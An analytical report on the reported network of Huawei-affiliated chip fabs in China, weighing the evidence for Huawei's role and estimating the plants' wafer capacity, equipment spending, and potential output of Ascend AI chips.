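# Estimated production capacity of Huawei-affiliated chip plants

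## The plants and the evidence that Huawei is behind them

Huawei, a Shenzhen maker of telecoms equipment and phones, also designs AI chips, which it sells under the name Ascend. TSMC, the world's leading contract chipmaker, based in Taiwan, manufactured Huawei's most advanced designs until 2020, when US export rules ended the arrangement. Huawei turned to SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, and still relied on it for processors in July 2026, according to TechRadar's *Leaving Apple, Intel, and Nvidia in the dust*. Since 2023, a US trade group, journalists and analysts have reported that Huawei is also preparing its own chip supply through plants that other companies own on paper. Huawei denies this. If the reports are right, the plants could raise the number of AI chips China makes, partly by using foreign machines that suppliers need a US licence to sell to Huawei.

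A fab is a factory that makes chips on wafers, thin discs of silicon that measure 300 mm (12 inches) across in most modern plants. Each wafer is cut into many dies, the small rectangles that become chips once packaged. Yield is the share of dies, or of packaged chips, that work as required. A node is a generation of manufacturing process, such as 28 nm or 7 nm, and smaller numbers are more advanced. A fab's capacity is usually measured in wafers per month (wpm). The figure can refer to what the fab is designed to process (planned capacity), what its fitted tools could process (installed) or what it processes now (running).

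An AI chip needs logic dies, which do the calculating, and memory. DRAM is the standard working memory of computers. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is DRAM stacked beside the logic dies, and an Ascend chip is unfinished without it. It matters what each of these plants makes because a new logic fab and a new DRAM fab would relieve different shortages.

### The trade group's warning

In August 2023 Bloomberg News described a presentation that the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the chipmakers' trade group in Washington, had given to its members. According to Reuters' *Huawei is building secret network for chips, trade group warns* (2023), the SIA said that Huawei had moved into chip production in 2022, had acquired at least two existing plants, was building three others and was receiving an estimated $30 billion from the state. TechNode's *SIA raises concerns over Huawei's expanding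 chip facility networks in China* (2023) says the money came from the central government and the city of Shenzhen. Mobile World Live reports that, according to the SIA, Huawei hid its part by registering the plants under other companies' names. None of these accounts gives a wafer capacity for a single plant or for the group.

The presentation is weaker evidence than its later fame suggests. When Bloomberg asked about it, the SIA answered that the developments were "already publicly reported on by multiple media outlets months before" (quoted in Fox Business' *Huawei building secret chip network to dodge US sanctions*). So it was largely a digest of press reports for a meeting on market trends. The $30 billion figure has still been widely repeated. TechRadar was using it in 2026, and *Fab Whack-A-Mole* (Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Kundojjala, 2024), a study by the chip analysts SemiAnalysis,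 changed it into Huawei's state funding for a single year. These look like separate estimates but seem to derive from the same one.

### The companies

Tom's Hardware's *Huawei Builds Secret Fab Network to Avoid U.S. Sanctions* names the five plants of 2023. It reports that Huawei had acquired fabs from Fujian Jinhua and Si'En and was helping Pengxinwei and Pensun build theirs, while SwaySure was a state-backed company that would supply Huawei. Later lists are longer, and the fullest comes from the South Korean outlet The Elec. Tsai and Li summarise it in *Huawei's quiet IDM ambition* for the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. The Financial Times published its own investigation in May 2025, which TrendForce's *Huawei Reportedly Builds 7nm AI Chip Line* (2025) summarises.

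| Company | Place | Registered owner | Products and node | Reported link to Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei (PXW) | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city investment fund | Image sensors and radio chips in the 2023 account; logic in later ones, node disputed | A former Huawei executive founded it; Huawei helped build the fab |
| Pensun (PST, Pengxinxu) | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city investment fund | Logic at 28/40 nm; phone chips in later accounts | Huawei helped build the fab |
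| SwaySure (SWX) | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city investment fund | DRAM for cars, consumer electronics and wearables | Supplies Huawei; shares staff and technology |
| Si'En | Qingdao | Qingdao state-assets agency | Microcontrollers at 28–180 nm; power chips | Huawei acquired a fab |
| Pengjin | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city investment fund | Power chips | Appears in later lists; site faces Pengxinwei's |
| Fujian Jinhua | Fujian province | State-owned | Commodity DRAM | Huawei acquired a fab |
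| DGGMT | Dongguan | Dongguan state-assets agency | Phone chips | The Elec's industry sources |
| SiCarrier | Shenzhen | Shenzhen city investment fund | Chipmaking equipment | Spun out of a Huawei laboratory |

Pengxinwei and Pensun are easy to confuse because they have the same owner and Pensun's Chinese name, Pengxinxu, differs from Pengxinwei by one syllable. But they have separate fabs. Patel and colleagues place a new Pensun fab next to an SMIC fab, and Pengxinwei's fab across the street from Pengjin's.

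Accounts also disagree about whether Pengxinwei can make advanced logic chips, the question that matters most for AI. Tom's Hardware's report on the SIA presentation said that none of the five plants would be able to make advanced processors. A year later, Patel and colleagues called Pengxinwei an advanced logic producer. The Financial Times list, as reported by TrendForce, describes it as a maker of older logic chips. The accounts may differ partly because the company's plans changed, since a fab can start with less demanding chips and add tools later. But nobody has publicly identified a Pengxinwei chip that would show what the company can make, as the 7 nm phone processor did for SMIC.

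Si'En looks more ordinary. Zhang Rujing, a co-founder of SMIC, started it, and its reported products are cheap controllers and power devices for cars and appliances. *Chinese semiconductor thread II*, a forum thread, reposts a news report that a Huawei task force helped Si'En build two more plants and begin test production at 14 nm. The repost doesn't identify the report's publisher, so the claim deserves little weight on its own.

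SwaySure is the group's memory maker. EqualOcean reported that the company started in March 2022 with 5 billion yuan of registered capital, all from Shenzhen state assets, and hired Yukio Sakamoto, a former president of the Japanese DRAM company Elpida. SwaySure has also been researching how to stack and package HBM, according to Asia Business Daily, which would tie it directly to the Ascend line.

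SiCarrier mainly makes chipmaking tools. In March 2025 it showed about 30 machines for etching, deposition and testing at a trade fair in Shanghai. It also has a site in Guanlan, a district of Shenzhen, beside two of the reported fabs. Some accounts count this site as a chip plant, which may be a mistake. A toolmaker needs a working line to test its machines, and such a line can look like a fab from above even if it doesn't produce chips for sale.

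### How good the evidence is

Ownership is the best-documented part of the case, and several of the companies belong to the city of Shenzhen. Stokols (2026), in *China's Chip cities*, reports that the Chinese corporate registry lists Shenzhen Major Industry Investment Group, a municipal investment company, as SiCarrier's sole owner. Tsai and Li write that the same group owns all of Pengxinwei, Pensun, SwaySure and Pengjin. Common ownership makes it easy for these companies to coordinate, but Huawei is not an owner. According to Tsai and Li, Bloomberg reported in 2023 that the government had set up the investment group to support Huawei, and that Huawei had put its own money into Pengxinwei, Pensun and SwaySure. Huawei's reported investment is hard to reconcile with a register that lists the city as sole owner, unless Huawei provided the money without taking shares. Other cities own Si'En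 and DGGMT.

Most of the evidence that the plants share staff and technology with Huawei comes from unnamed sources. According to Asia Business Daily, the Financial Times found that Huawei was bringing in investment for SiCarrier and SwaySure and sharing staff and technology with them. An insider told The Elec that everyone in the industry regards the companies on its list as Huawei's, and that factory employees say the same. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* describes fabs staffed by Huawei employees, and SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei owns and operates them.

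The House Select Committee on the CCP (2024), a US congressional panel on China, made similar points in a letter to the Commerce Secretary. It said that former Huawei executives ran SwaySure and that the two companies collaborated on research and supply. For this, the letter cites a discussion-forum post and a question-and-answer page on the Chinese search site Baidu. The claims may well be true, but the only evidence the letter adds is material that anyone could post online.

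Financial Times reporters went to places near the Guanlan sites, spoke to several people familiar with them and obtained satellite images, according to OODA Loop's *Satellite images reveal Huawei's advanced chip production line in China*. The images show three complexes in the same distinctive style, which went up quickly after construction began in 2022. They are good evidence that the plants exist and that one planner was probably behind them, but that planner could as easily be the city as Huawei. OODA Loop also reports that in 2023 the Taiwanese firm Cica-Huntek listed contracts for chemical supply systems at Pensun and Pengxinwei on its website, then removed the reference when Bloomberg asked about it. This confirms that both companies were fitting out fabs, but only suggests that Huawei was involved.

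The only official source that attaches Huawei's name to any of these firms is the US Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of organisations to which suppliers may not sell controlled goods without a licence. *Additions and Modifications to the Entity List* (2024), published by the department's Bureau of Industry and Security, gives six aliases for SiCarrier, two of which are "Huawei Starlight Engineering Department" and "Huawei Starlight Department". This is a strong claim, because an alias treats SiCarrier and a department of Huawei as the same organisation. The Bureau gives no such alias for Pensun, SwaySure or Si'En. It lists Pensun and SwaySure at the same office, on floors 54 to 56 of a building in Shenzhen's Longhua district, which supports the view that the two firms work closely together.

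The Bureau said it listed all four companies because they "pose a significant risk of contributing to the efforts of Huawei" to make advanced chips in China. An ordinary supplier could also pose that risk. TechRadar goes further and interprets the listings as a sign that US investigators concluded the companies function as one network. The Bureau may believe this, but it did not say so, and it has not published the evidence it used. The same rule tightened the existing entries of Pengxinwei and Fujian Jinhua, but the Bureau did not mention Huawei in its reasons for those changes.

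This evidence may also be somewhat circular. In March 2024 Bloomberg reported that Washington was considering a blacklist of Chinese chip companies, and the SIA presentation had named most of the candidates, according to the South China Morning Post's *US said to weigh sanctions against Huawei's secretive Chinese semiconductor supply network*. The presentation had drawn on press reports, and the congressional letter also cited the press. The government has its own intelligence, so its listings are probably based on more than these sources, but outsiders cannot tell how much more.

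Huawei did not answer Reuters' questions in August 2023. It has since denied any connection with SiCarrier or SwaySure, and it-daily's *Huawei Reportedly Plans In-House DRAM Production with SwaySure* notes that it has rejected reports that it operates a network of state-backed fabs. The denials are hard to reconcile with the alias and with a September 2026 Financial Times report that Huawei was testing a Chinese lithography machine (the tool that prints circuits onto wafers) on its own production lines. TNW's *China's answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports* covers both that report and Huawei's denial of any affiliation with SiCarrier.

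According to Stokols, whose description fits most of this evidence, Huawei supplies technical direction and demand while state investment companies hold the facilities. If so, Huawei could truthfully say that it does not own the firms and still decide much of what they do. The evidence of Huawei's role is strongest for SiCarrier and fairly strong for SwaySure, Pensun and Pengxinwei. For Si'En and Fujian Jinhua, it depends heavily on the 2023 reports of acquisitions, and for DGGMT it comes only from The Elec's sources.

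New claims also need to be checked against older reports. In July 2026 a story spread that Huawei, SwaySure and the authorities had agreed to build a memory fab together. tbreak traced it to a single X account, which also said that a former TSMC director would be chief executive and a former Elpida executive would be the strategist. The House committee cites a June 2022 Chinese headline about SwaySure's original team that closely matches those details, so at least part of the story was probably four years old.

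### Why the counts differ

The published totals count different things. The SIA's 2023 total of five covered plants anywhere in China, two of them existing and three under construction. The Financial Times described three sites in one district and mentioned other companies' fabs separately. DIGITIMES Asia's *Huawei's shadow fabs* (2025) counts three companies: Pengxinwei, SwaySure and Pensun. The Elec counted seven firms with 11 fabs, or up to 20 facilities including research centres. Including every semiconductor company that Huawei's investment arms have backed would add far more names. TrendForce's *Huawei-Related Firms Spur China's Chip Buildout Across Materials, Photoresist, and EDA* (2025) cites a Nikkei count of over 60, but most of these companies make materials, software or parts, and holding a minority stake in a supplier is very different from running a fab.

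Later articles most often repeat The Elec's total of 11 fabs, but the figures Tsai and Li present add up to more. They assign five production fabs to Si'En and two each to Pengxinwei and Pensun. They also assign three to SwaySure, based on The Elec's reading of satellite images, which makes 12 without counting Fujian Jinhua's active lines or anything at Dongguan. Some of these may be unfinished shells, or phases of one building that another analyst would count once. The same article puts at least five of the fabs below 7 nm, including sites of Si'En and SwaySure. Si'En's known products are at 28 nm and above, and SwaySure makes DRAM, to which logic node names do not properly apply. Wccftech's *Huawei strengthens its grip over the chip supply chain* gives the claim as 7 nm, which is less surprising but still unproven.

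Two summaries of a Financial Times investigation disagree about the status of Huawei's own Guanlan plant. heise online's *Huawei is now apparently also a chip manufacturer* reported it in operation in May 2025, while TrendForce described construction as nearly complete and full operation as at least a year away.

The most consequential disagreement is over who runs that plant. The Financial Times identified it as Huawei's own, a 7 nm line for phone processors and Ascend chips. The Elec's sources think it is more likely one of SwaySure's, and say that one of SwaySure's three fabs uses only Chinese tools from SiCarrier. The two outlets presumably had different sources, so their agreement that Huawei is behind the complex lends that claim some support. But if The Elec is right, the building best known as Huawei's first advanced logic fab would make memory and no Ascend dies.

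## Estimates of how many wafers the plants can produce

The plants' effect on chip supply depends on how many wafers they can process. Official figures are scarce, so analysts estimate capacity from project plans, satellite images, tool purchases and comparisons with SMIC. These estimates are hard to compare because some are for planned capacity and others are for capacity already in operation.

Installed capacity can fall short of the plan because it depends on the scarcest group of tools. A fab with enough lithography machines for 20,000 wpm but enough etching machines for only 12,000 can process only 12,000. Installed capacity also depends on the product, since a more complex chip goes through the same machines more times. Running capacity is lower than installed capacity if the fab is still tuning its process or is short of orders. 润西微电子's *华润微电子 12 吋功率半导体晶圆生产线项目竣工环境保护验收监测报告表* (2023),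 an environmental report on an unrelated power-chip fab in Chongqing, gives all three figures. The owner had designed and equipped the fab for 30,000 wpm, and it was processing 25,000 during the acceptance check.

The gap between current and planned capacity can be much wider at a new fab. Evertiq's *China is beefing up its wafer capacity* reproduces tables by the research firm TrendForce, apparently from 2023. They list SMIC's SN1 fab in Shanghai at 15,000 wafers per month, with 35,000 planned, and its SN2 fab at zero, also with 35,000 planned.

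### Project documents and press reports

Chinese environmental filings often state how many wafers a project is designed to produce. The press does not seem to have reported such a figure for Pengxinwei or Pensun, though a local filing may well contain one. Tsai and Li repeat The Elec's description of Pengxinwei as the largest company in the group, but they give only wafer sizes, not the number of wafers the plants can produce. Of the nine fabs they assign to Si'En, Pengxinwei and Pensun, eight process 300 mm wafers and one processes 200 mm wafers.

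Si'En is better documented. TrendForce's tables list its 200 mm line at 30,000 wpm, rising to 50,000, and its 300 mm second phase at 30,000 wpm, rising to 80,000. A 300 mm wafer has 2.25 times the area of a 200 mm one, so 50,000 of the smaller wafers have the same total area as about 22,000 of the larger. TrendForce calls the lower figures "current capacity", which probably means installed capacity, but it also lists both lines as under construction, so even those figures may be too high.

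Some rows in the tables appear to be wrong. One gives a China Resources fab in Shenzhen a planned capacity of 480,000 wpm. That is more than twice the plan for any completed fab on the list, and is probably due to a misplaced decimal point. Another lists a "Huawei Technologies" fab in Jilin with 5,000 wpm. That fab probably belongs to Jilin Sino-Microelectronics, an unrelated company whose short Chinese name is also written "Huawei" in Latin letters.

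The largest figure for any of the plants is 140,000 wpm, for a joint SwaySure and Huawei fab reported in July 2026. *Huawei Aims To Reduce The DRAM Supply Shortage* (Sohail, 2026) gives this figure and says the fab would start with 28 nm DRAM. *Huawei reportedly backs 12-inch DRAM fab to reduce memory dependence* (Li, 2026) places the fab in Shenzhen. Its capacity would be more than half of the roughly 250,000 wpm that SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 for CXMT, China's main DRAM maker. Huawei denies the story, according to TechRadar.

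It-daily's *China’s Memory Manufacturing Push* attributes the figure of 140,000 wafers per month to industry sources, but Sohail's only source is the X account behind the original story. Wccftech, which published Sohail's article, rated the rumour 55% plausible and gave it one point out of five for corroboration. The story's management details match the team that Kim described in 2022 in *China Ignites Ambition for 'Semiconductor Rise'*, and the figure may be equally old. One member of that team, Yukio Sakamoto, had died by May 2025, when Tsai and Li called him "the late". Table.Media's *Memory chip champion planned* (2022) cites Taiwanese websites that described a 300 billion yuan SwaySure factory due in early 2024. The 140,000 figure could be the target of that earlier plan, although no 2022 account containing it has been found.

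The most recent reporting on the advanced logic plants covers their status but gives no wafer counts. KrASIA's *China aims for fivefold increase in advanced chip output*, which carries a Nikkei Asia report from February 2026, describes Pengxinwei as a research base for Huawei with pilot lines for test production. Pilot lines are used to prove a process and are normally much smaller than production lines. The report also says Dongguan Guangmao, apparently the company The Elec calls DGGMT, is preparing to make chips.

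| Plant | Wafers per month | Wafer size | Product and node | Date | Status and basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pengxinwei | No public figure found | 300 mm | Logic, node disputed | February 2026 | Pilot lines; insiders |
| Pensun | No public figure found | 300 mm | Logic, 28/40 nm | October 2024 | New fab; satellite images |
| SwaySure | 140,000 | 300 mm | DRAM, starting at 28 nm | July 2026 | Planned; one X account |
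| Si'En, first line | 30,000, rising to 50,000 | 200 mm | Older chips | About 2023 | Probably installed, then planned; analysts' count |
| Si'En, second phase | 30,000, rising to 80,000 | 300 mm | Older chips | About 2023 | Probably installed, then planned; analysts' count |
| Fujian Jinhua | 0, rising to 60,000 | 300 mm | DRAM | About 2023 | Probably installed, then planned; analysts' count |
| Pengjin | No public figure found | Not reported | Power chips | October 2024 | Cleanroom under construction; satellite images |
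| DGGMT | No public figure found | Not reported | Logic, aiming below 10 nm | February 2026 | In preparation; insiders |
| SiCarrier's Guanlan site | No public figure found | Not reported | Possibly a test line for tools | May 2025 | Built since 2022; satellite images |
| Three unnamed plants for Huawei, combined | Above 20,000 or above 45,000, depending on the baseline | Presumably 300 mm | AI chips, presumably 7 nm | August 2025 | Planned; inferred from a comparison with SMIC |

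### Satellite images

Planet Labs satellite images, which heise online reproduced from the Financial Times, show the Guanlan site in 2022 and in April 2025. Such images are good evidence of when a plant was built, and they can also give a rough upper limit on its capacity. To estimate that limit, an analyst measures the roof, estimates how much of the building is cleanroom (the filtered space where the tools stand), and divides the cleanroom area by the floor space that similar fabs need per wafer. Finished gas, water and power systems outside would suggest that a fab is close to starting production.

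Pictures of a fab's roof reveal very little about the tools inside. A finished shell can stand empty, and a fab can gain a great deal of capacity without any change outside. For example, the Beijing chipmaker Yandong built 40,000 wpm of capacity inside an existing building, according to 燕东微电子's *基于成套国产装备的特色工艺 12 吋集成电路生产线项目竣工环境保护验收意见*, the environmental acceptance document for one of its lines. Work began in June 2022 and finished in July 2024, and trial operation started in January 2025.

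It is also hard to tell from images what a building is used for. Logic and DRAM fabs look much alike from above, so pictures of Huawei's reported Guanlan plant cannot settle the dispute over it. This may be why nobody seems to have published a wafer estimate based on them. Tsai and Li describe ten research sites belonging to companies in the network, some so large that analysts suspect limited manufacturing there. The third phase of one Dongguan complex has an estimated cost of $4.3 billion, as much as a large fab.

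### Equipment purchases

Spending on tools is a closer guide to the equipment inside the plants. In October 2024, Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei's network would spend $7.3 billion on foreign chipmaking equipment that year, up 27% from 2023 and from almost nothing in 2022. That would make it the world's fourth-largest buyer. The estimate covers the whole network, including memory, packaging and optics as well as logic.

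Dividing the funding by the cost of one wafer per month of capacity gives an estimate of how many wafers the plants can produce. DIGITIMES's *Chinese chipmaker raises CNY4.02 billion to build 28nm-55nm specialty process platform* reports that a Beijing project backed by Yandong will cost 33 billion yuan for 50,000 wpm at 28–55 nm. At the article's exchange rate of about 7.29 yuan to the dollar, that is roughly $90,500 per wafer of monthly capacity, so $7.3 billion would buy about 81,000 wpm.

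Yandong's line in the existing building was much cheaper, at 7.5 billion yuan for 40,000 wpm, or about $25,700 per wpm. At that price, the same money would buy 284,000 wpm. The line uses Chinese tools and a speciality process and needed no new building, so its cost is weak evidence of what foreign equipment costs. Still, the two projects involve the same company, and their costs per wpm differ by a factor of 3.5.

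Both figures also cover the whole project, including construction, while the $7.3 billion covers only tools. Correcting for this raises the wafer count, but adjusting for 7 nm production lowers it, probably by more. Without the most advanced lithography machines, which China cannot buy, a 7 nm fab has to print a single layer in several passes, with extra deposition and etching in between, so each wafer takes more machine time. Published costs for a Chinese 7 nm line are hard to find, so the multiplier of three in the table below is only an illustration.

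| Assumption | Cost per wafer of monthly capacity | Capacity for $7.3 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Yandong's line in an existing building | $25,700 | 284,000 wpm |
| 28–55 nm project, whole cost | $90,500 | 81,000 wpm |
| 28–55 nm project, tools assumed to be three-quarters of the cost | $67,900 | 108,000 wpm |
| 7 nm, assuming three times that tool cost | $203,700 | 36,000 wpm |
| The same, if only half the tools go into logic lines | $203,700 for each wafer | 18,000 wpm |

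The last row matters because purchased tools are not necessarily in use. Patel and colleagues point out that a buyer can have tools delivered to a warehouse and move them into any fab later. SemiAnalysis wrote in 2025 that Huawei was also buying tools to take apart and copy. Some tools may have gone towards expanding SMIC's capacity. Wccftech's *China's Huawei Can Make ~750,000 Advanced AI Chips Despite US Sanctions* summarises work by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Industry sources told CSIS that Si'En, Pensun and a Huawei fab in Dongguan had acquired equipment SMIC needed, and that SMIC aimed to use these machines to help it reach 50,000 wpm at 7 nm by the end of 2025. Counting the same tools towards both Huawei's and SMIC's capacity would inflate China's total.

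The spending estimates are also hard to reconcile. If spending grew 27% to $7.3 billion in 2024, it was about $5.7 billion in 2023, for a two-year total of about $13 billion. In September 2025 SemiAnalysis put Huawei's purchases at "over $9B". SemiAnalysis may have left out some of the affiliated companies, or the 2024 figure, which was partly a forecast, may have been too high.

The same arithmetic is more useful for checking plans. At the 28–55 nm project's cost per unit of capacity, SwaySure would need about 92 billion yuan for its planned 140,000 wpm, more than 18 times its registered capital. That capital, 5 billion yuan, would pay for fewer than 8,000 wpm. However, DRAM costs differ from logic costs, and Shenzhen could supply more money.

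### The comparison with SMIC

In August 2025 the Financial Times reported that a plant dedicated to Huawei's AI chips would begin production by the end of the year, with two more to follow in 2026. According to a Reuters summary carried by The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, the three plants together could surpass the then-current capacity of similar lines at SMIC. TrendForce's *China Reportedly to Triple AI Chip Output Next Year* (2025) specifies that this comparison applies "once fully ramped". The plants' ownership was unclear, and Huawei said it had no plans for plants of its own.

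If the report is right, the three plants are designed to produce at least as much as SMIC could at the time. But estimates of SMIC's capacity vary widely. SemiAnalysis called 45,000 wafers per month (wpm) a conservative estimate for SMIC's lines at 7 nm and below by the end of 2025, rising to 60,000 in 2026 and 80,000 in 2027. The low estimate is 20,000 wpm. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei's sources, reports national output of fewer than 20,000 wafers in February 2026 and a target of 100,000 within one to two years. Asia Economy's *Nikkei Asia* confirms that the target is monthly.

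The three plants' combined minimum capacity is therefore between 20,000 and 45,000 wpm, or an average of about 7,000 to 15,000 each. This range is inferred, because the Financial Times gave no wafer count and its sources said only that the plants "could" pass SMIC. The true minimum might be lower than the low baseline implies, because Nikkei's figure covers all of China and dates from six months later.

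The baselines may differ partly because SemiAnalysis estimated capacity, while Nikkei's sources described output. A manufacturer with tools for 45,000 wafers a month could be finishing fewer than 20,000 while it struggles with a difficult process. But that would leave more than half the capacity unused at a time of strong demand, so at least one estimate is probably wrong as well. Tom's Hardware's *China to increase leading edge chip output by 5x in two years* cites a UBS estimate that supports the lower figure. UBS put China's capacity at 22/28 nm and below at 30,000–50,000 wpm, and the 7 nm lines can only be part of that.

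The claim has also become stronger as others repeated it. SemiAnalysis described reports that the fabs' production could "entirely exceed SMIC" by 2026, omitting that the original claim compared only similar lines and applied only once the plants were fully ramped up. SMIC's older fabs process far more wafers than its 7 nm lines do. SMIC also planned to double its 7 nm capacity in 2026, so if that expansion succeeded, three plants that matched its 2025 level would still be well behind it.

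### What was running by late 2026

No public report seems to confirm that the first plant started on time. In May 2025, heise online described Huawei's Guanlan plant as operating, but the Financial Times was still writing about a first start-up that August, and neither gave a production figure. In February 2026, two months after the deadline, Nikkei's sources described pilot lines at Pengxinwei and preparations at Dongguan Guangmao. If one of the plants had begun volume production by then, its output and SMIC's would both have to be included in the national total of fewer than 20,000 wafers.

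Later evidence is consistent with this. In its 2026 analysis, Epoch AI, a research group that models AI chip production, names SMIC as Huawei's manufacturing partner and attributes no output to the affiliated logic fabs. It expects SwaySure to have meaningful HBM capacity only towards 2030. *AI半導体量産に走る「ファーウェイ」* (2026), in the October issue of the Japanese business magazine FACTA, says Huawei has begun moves to open manufacturing sites, which is a much weaker claim than saying they are in full production.

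The older-generation plants had probably moved beyond pilot production. The 2023 tables already listed capacity for Si'En's lines, and Nikkei described Fujian Jinhua as a working production line on which Chinese firms test new equipment and materials. For advanced logic, the public evidence supports pilot production at most. A secretive company could have started a volume line without anyone reporting it, but there is no basis yet for adding 20,000 or 45,000 wpm to China's running capacity.

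## How the plants add to China's output of AI chips

The plants can raise China's output of AI chips by passing chipmaking tools to SMIC, making 7 nm logic dies themselves, or making memory. Only the transfer of tools has reportedly happened. Logic production was still a plan in February 2026, with pilot lines at most. SwaySure's new DRAM fab is unconfirmed, and the idea that it will supply HBM for Ascend chips is mostly conjecture.

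### The tools that went to SMIC

The account of the transfer comes from Gregory Allen's March 2025 CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*. At that time, SMIC's only working 7 nm line was in its SN2 fab in Shanghai. Industry sources told Allen that SMIC had enough lithography machines from the Dutch company ASML to process 85,000 wpm across SN2 and SN1, its 14 nm fab. But it produced only about 20,000 wpm at 7 nm because it lacked American machines for etching, deposition, inspection and measurement.

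Si'En, Pensun and Huawei's fab in Dongguan had bought such machines legally. US rules barred sales of this equipment to certain customers and for certain uses, but not to China as a whole. Si'En and Pensun told their American suppliers that they would make only chips less advanced than 14 nm, and they denied any affiliation with Huawei. A source described the buying strategy as "buy everything you can, while you can". The two companies then had too few customers to use everything they had bought, and some machines never ran.

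The companies negotiated a sale to SMIC in the last quarter of 2024 and completed it in the first quarter of 2025. Allen's sources believed that by then all the equipment SMIC wanted was at SN2, either installed or awaiting installation. The account gives specific dates, machines and motives, but it relies on unnamed sources. If it is right, the transfer could raise China's output with little loss of production elsewhere, since the machines had been idle, but they are no longer available for a future line at Pensun or Si'En.

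SMIC expected the new equipment to raise its 7 nm capacity to 50,000 wpm by the end of 2025. It had earlier indicated that SN1 and SN2 had floor space for 85,000 wpm in total, split evenly, or about 42,500 each. To reach 50,000 wpm, SMIC would have had to make some 7 nm chips at SN1 or fit more tools into SN2 than it had planned.

It is still unclear whether SMIC reached 50,000 wafers a month. SemiAnalysis had modelled it as approaching that level in 2025, but Nikkei's sources put the whole country below 20,000 in February 2026. SMIC's published capacity doesn't show which estimate is closer, because it combines all its nodes. TrendForce reports 1.1 million 200 mm-equivalent wafers a month for the second quarter of 2026, or about 490,000 at 300 mm, and a 7 nm line making 20,000 or 50,000 wafers a month would be a small part of that.

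A remark by Zhao Haijun, SMIC's co-chief executive, fits the lower figure better. According to Tom's Hardware, he told investors in early 2026 that SMIC had bought some key tools before it could get the supporting equipment, so the tools might not form production lines that year. He did not say which node he meant, but the purchases from Si'En and Pensun were supposed to fix the same kind of imbalance.

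The transfer therefore added between almost nothing and 30,000 wpm to SMIC's 7 nm lines. The top of that range is probably too high even if SMIC met its target, because SMIC was also buying foreign tools directly. The machines may also have helped SMIC get more chips from the same wafers by improving its yield. Allen names the shortage of inspection and measurement tools as one reason SMIC struggled to do this.

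### From wafers to chips

The logic die of the Ascend 910B measures 665.61 mm², and a 910C combines two of them. A standard approximation gives the number of whole dies on a wafer:

dies per wafer ≈ πd² / 4S − πd / √(2S)

Here d is the wafer's diameter in millimetres and S is the die's area. With d = 300, the first term is the wafer's area divided by the die's area, about 106. The second term subtracts the incomplete dies around the edge, about 26. That leaves 80, the same number Allen uses.

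If SMIC used all 50,000 wafers for Ascend chips, it would make 4 million dies a month. At a 20% yield, 800,000 of them would work, enough for 400,000 910Cs at two dies each. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75% of 910Cs survived packaging, which would leave 300,000 finished chips a month, or six per wafer.

| Wafers per month used for Ascend | Finished 910Cs at 20% yield | Finished 910Cs at 40% yield |
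|---|---|---|
| 50,000 (the whole target) | 300,000 a month; 3.6 million a year | 600,000 a month; 7.2 million a year |
| 30,000 (the planned increase) | 180,000 a month; 2.16 million a year | 360,000 a month; 4.32 million a year |
| 5,000 (10% of the target) | 30,000 a month; 360,000 a year | 60,000 a month; 720,000 a year |
| 3,000 (10% of the increase) | 18,000 a month; 216,000 a year | 36,000 a month; 432,000 a year |

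The 10% rows are closer to how SMIC allocates its capacity. Huawei also needs 7 nm wafers for phones, laptops and telecoms equipment, and SMIC has other customers. SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that Ascend chips used a relatively small share of SMIC's capacity, because small phone processors made better business sense while yields were poor.

SemiAnalysis also wrote that at most 20,000 wpm would be enough for "millions of Ascend die per month". That cannot be right for dies of this size, because 20,000 wafers hold only 1.6 million of them before defects. SemiAnalysis may have meant millions per year.

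The 40% yield comes from a February 2025 Financial Times report that cited two anonymous people. Allen's industry sources said that figure was wrong and the true yield was still 20%. He suggests the newspaper's sources may have counted dies that work with reduced performance, which Huawei's customers don't much want.

Yields on Huawei's phone chips provide a rough check on the yield of its Ascend AI chips. If defects fall at random, yield drops exponentially as dies get larger. Allen puts SMIC's yield on Huawei's phone processors at 50–70%, and Epoch AI gives the area of one such processor, the Kirin 9020, as 137 mm². At the same defect rate, the much larger Ascend die would have a yield between 3% and 18%. A 40% yield on the Ascend die would imply about 83% on the phone chip, well above Allen's range. AI chips can include spare circuits that keep a die usable despite a defect, so 40% is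 still possible, but 20% looks more likely for early 2025.

Yields probably rose after that. Bloomberg reported in September 2025 that Huawei had meaningfully improved its output over the summer, but that people familiar with the matter still found yields underwhelming (*Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*, carried by Gulf News).

Huawei's main AI chip for 2026, the Ascend 950, uses two dies of roughly 400 mm² each, which Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank mainly to improve yield. The formula gives about 143 such dies per wafer. At the defect rate implied by a 20% yield on the old die, 38% of the new ones would work, so a wafer would supply 54 good dies instead of 16. After the same packaging losses, that would leave about 20 finished chips per wafer. This is an extrapolation, since no measured yield is available and SMIC makes the 950 on a newer version of its process,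 which may have a higher defect rate. Computing power per wafer would also rise by less than the number of chips, because each 950 has less processing power than a 910C.

### Logic dies from the plants themselves

SemiAnalysis wrote in September 2025 that SMIC still made all of Huawei's high-volume chips, and no public evidence since then shows that an affiliated logic plant has moved beyond pilot production. If the three plants planned for Huawei reach volume production, every 10,000 wpm of capacity would produce 60,000 finished 910Cs a month at SMIC's early-2025 yields. A new fab would probably have lower yields at first, because engineers improve yield by running wafers and studying the failures. SemiAnalysis expects Huawei and SMIC to work on yields together, which could speed up that improvement. It also expects Huawei's own fabs to free capacity at SMIC for other designers, such as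 Cambricon, so some of the extra AI chips might not be Ascends.

China's 7 nm output could rise even if these plants haven't started, because Hua Hong, China's second-largest contract chipmaker, could also add to it. Hua Hong is not one of the Huawei-affiliated plants, though Nikkei reports that Huawei has given it technical help. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* says Hua Hong could be processing several thousand 7 nm wafers a month by the end of 2026.

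### The memory limit

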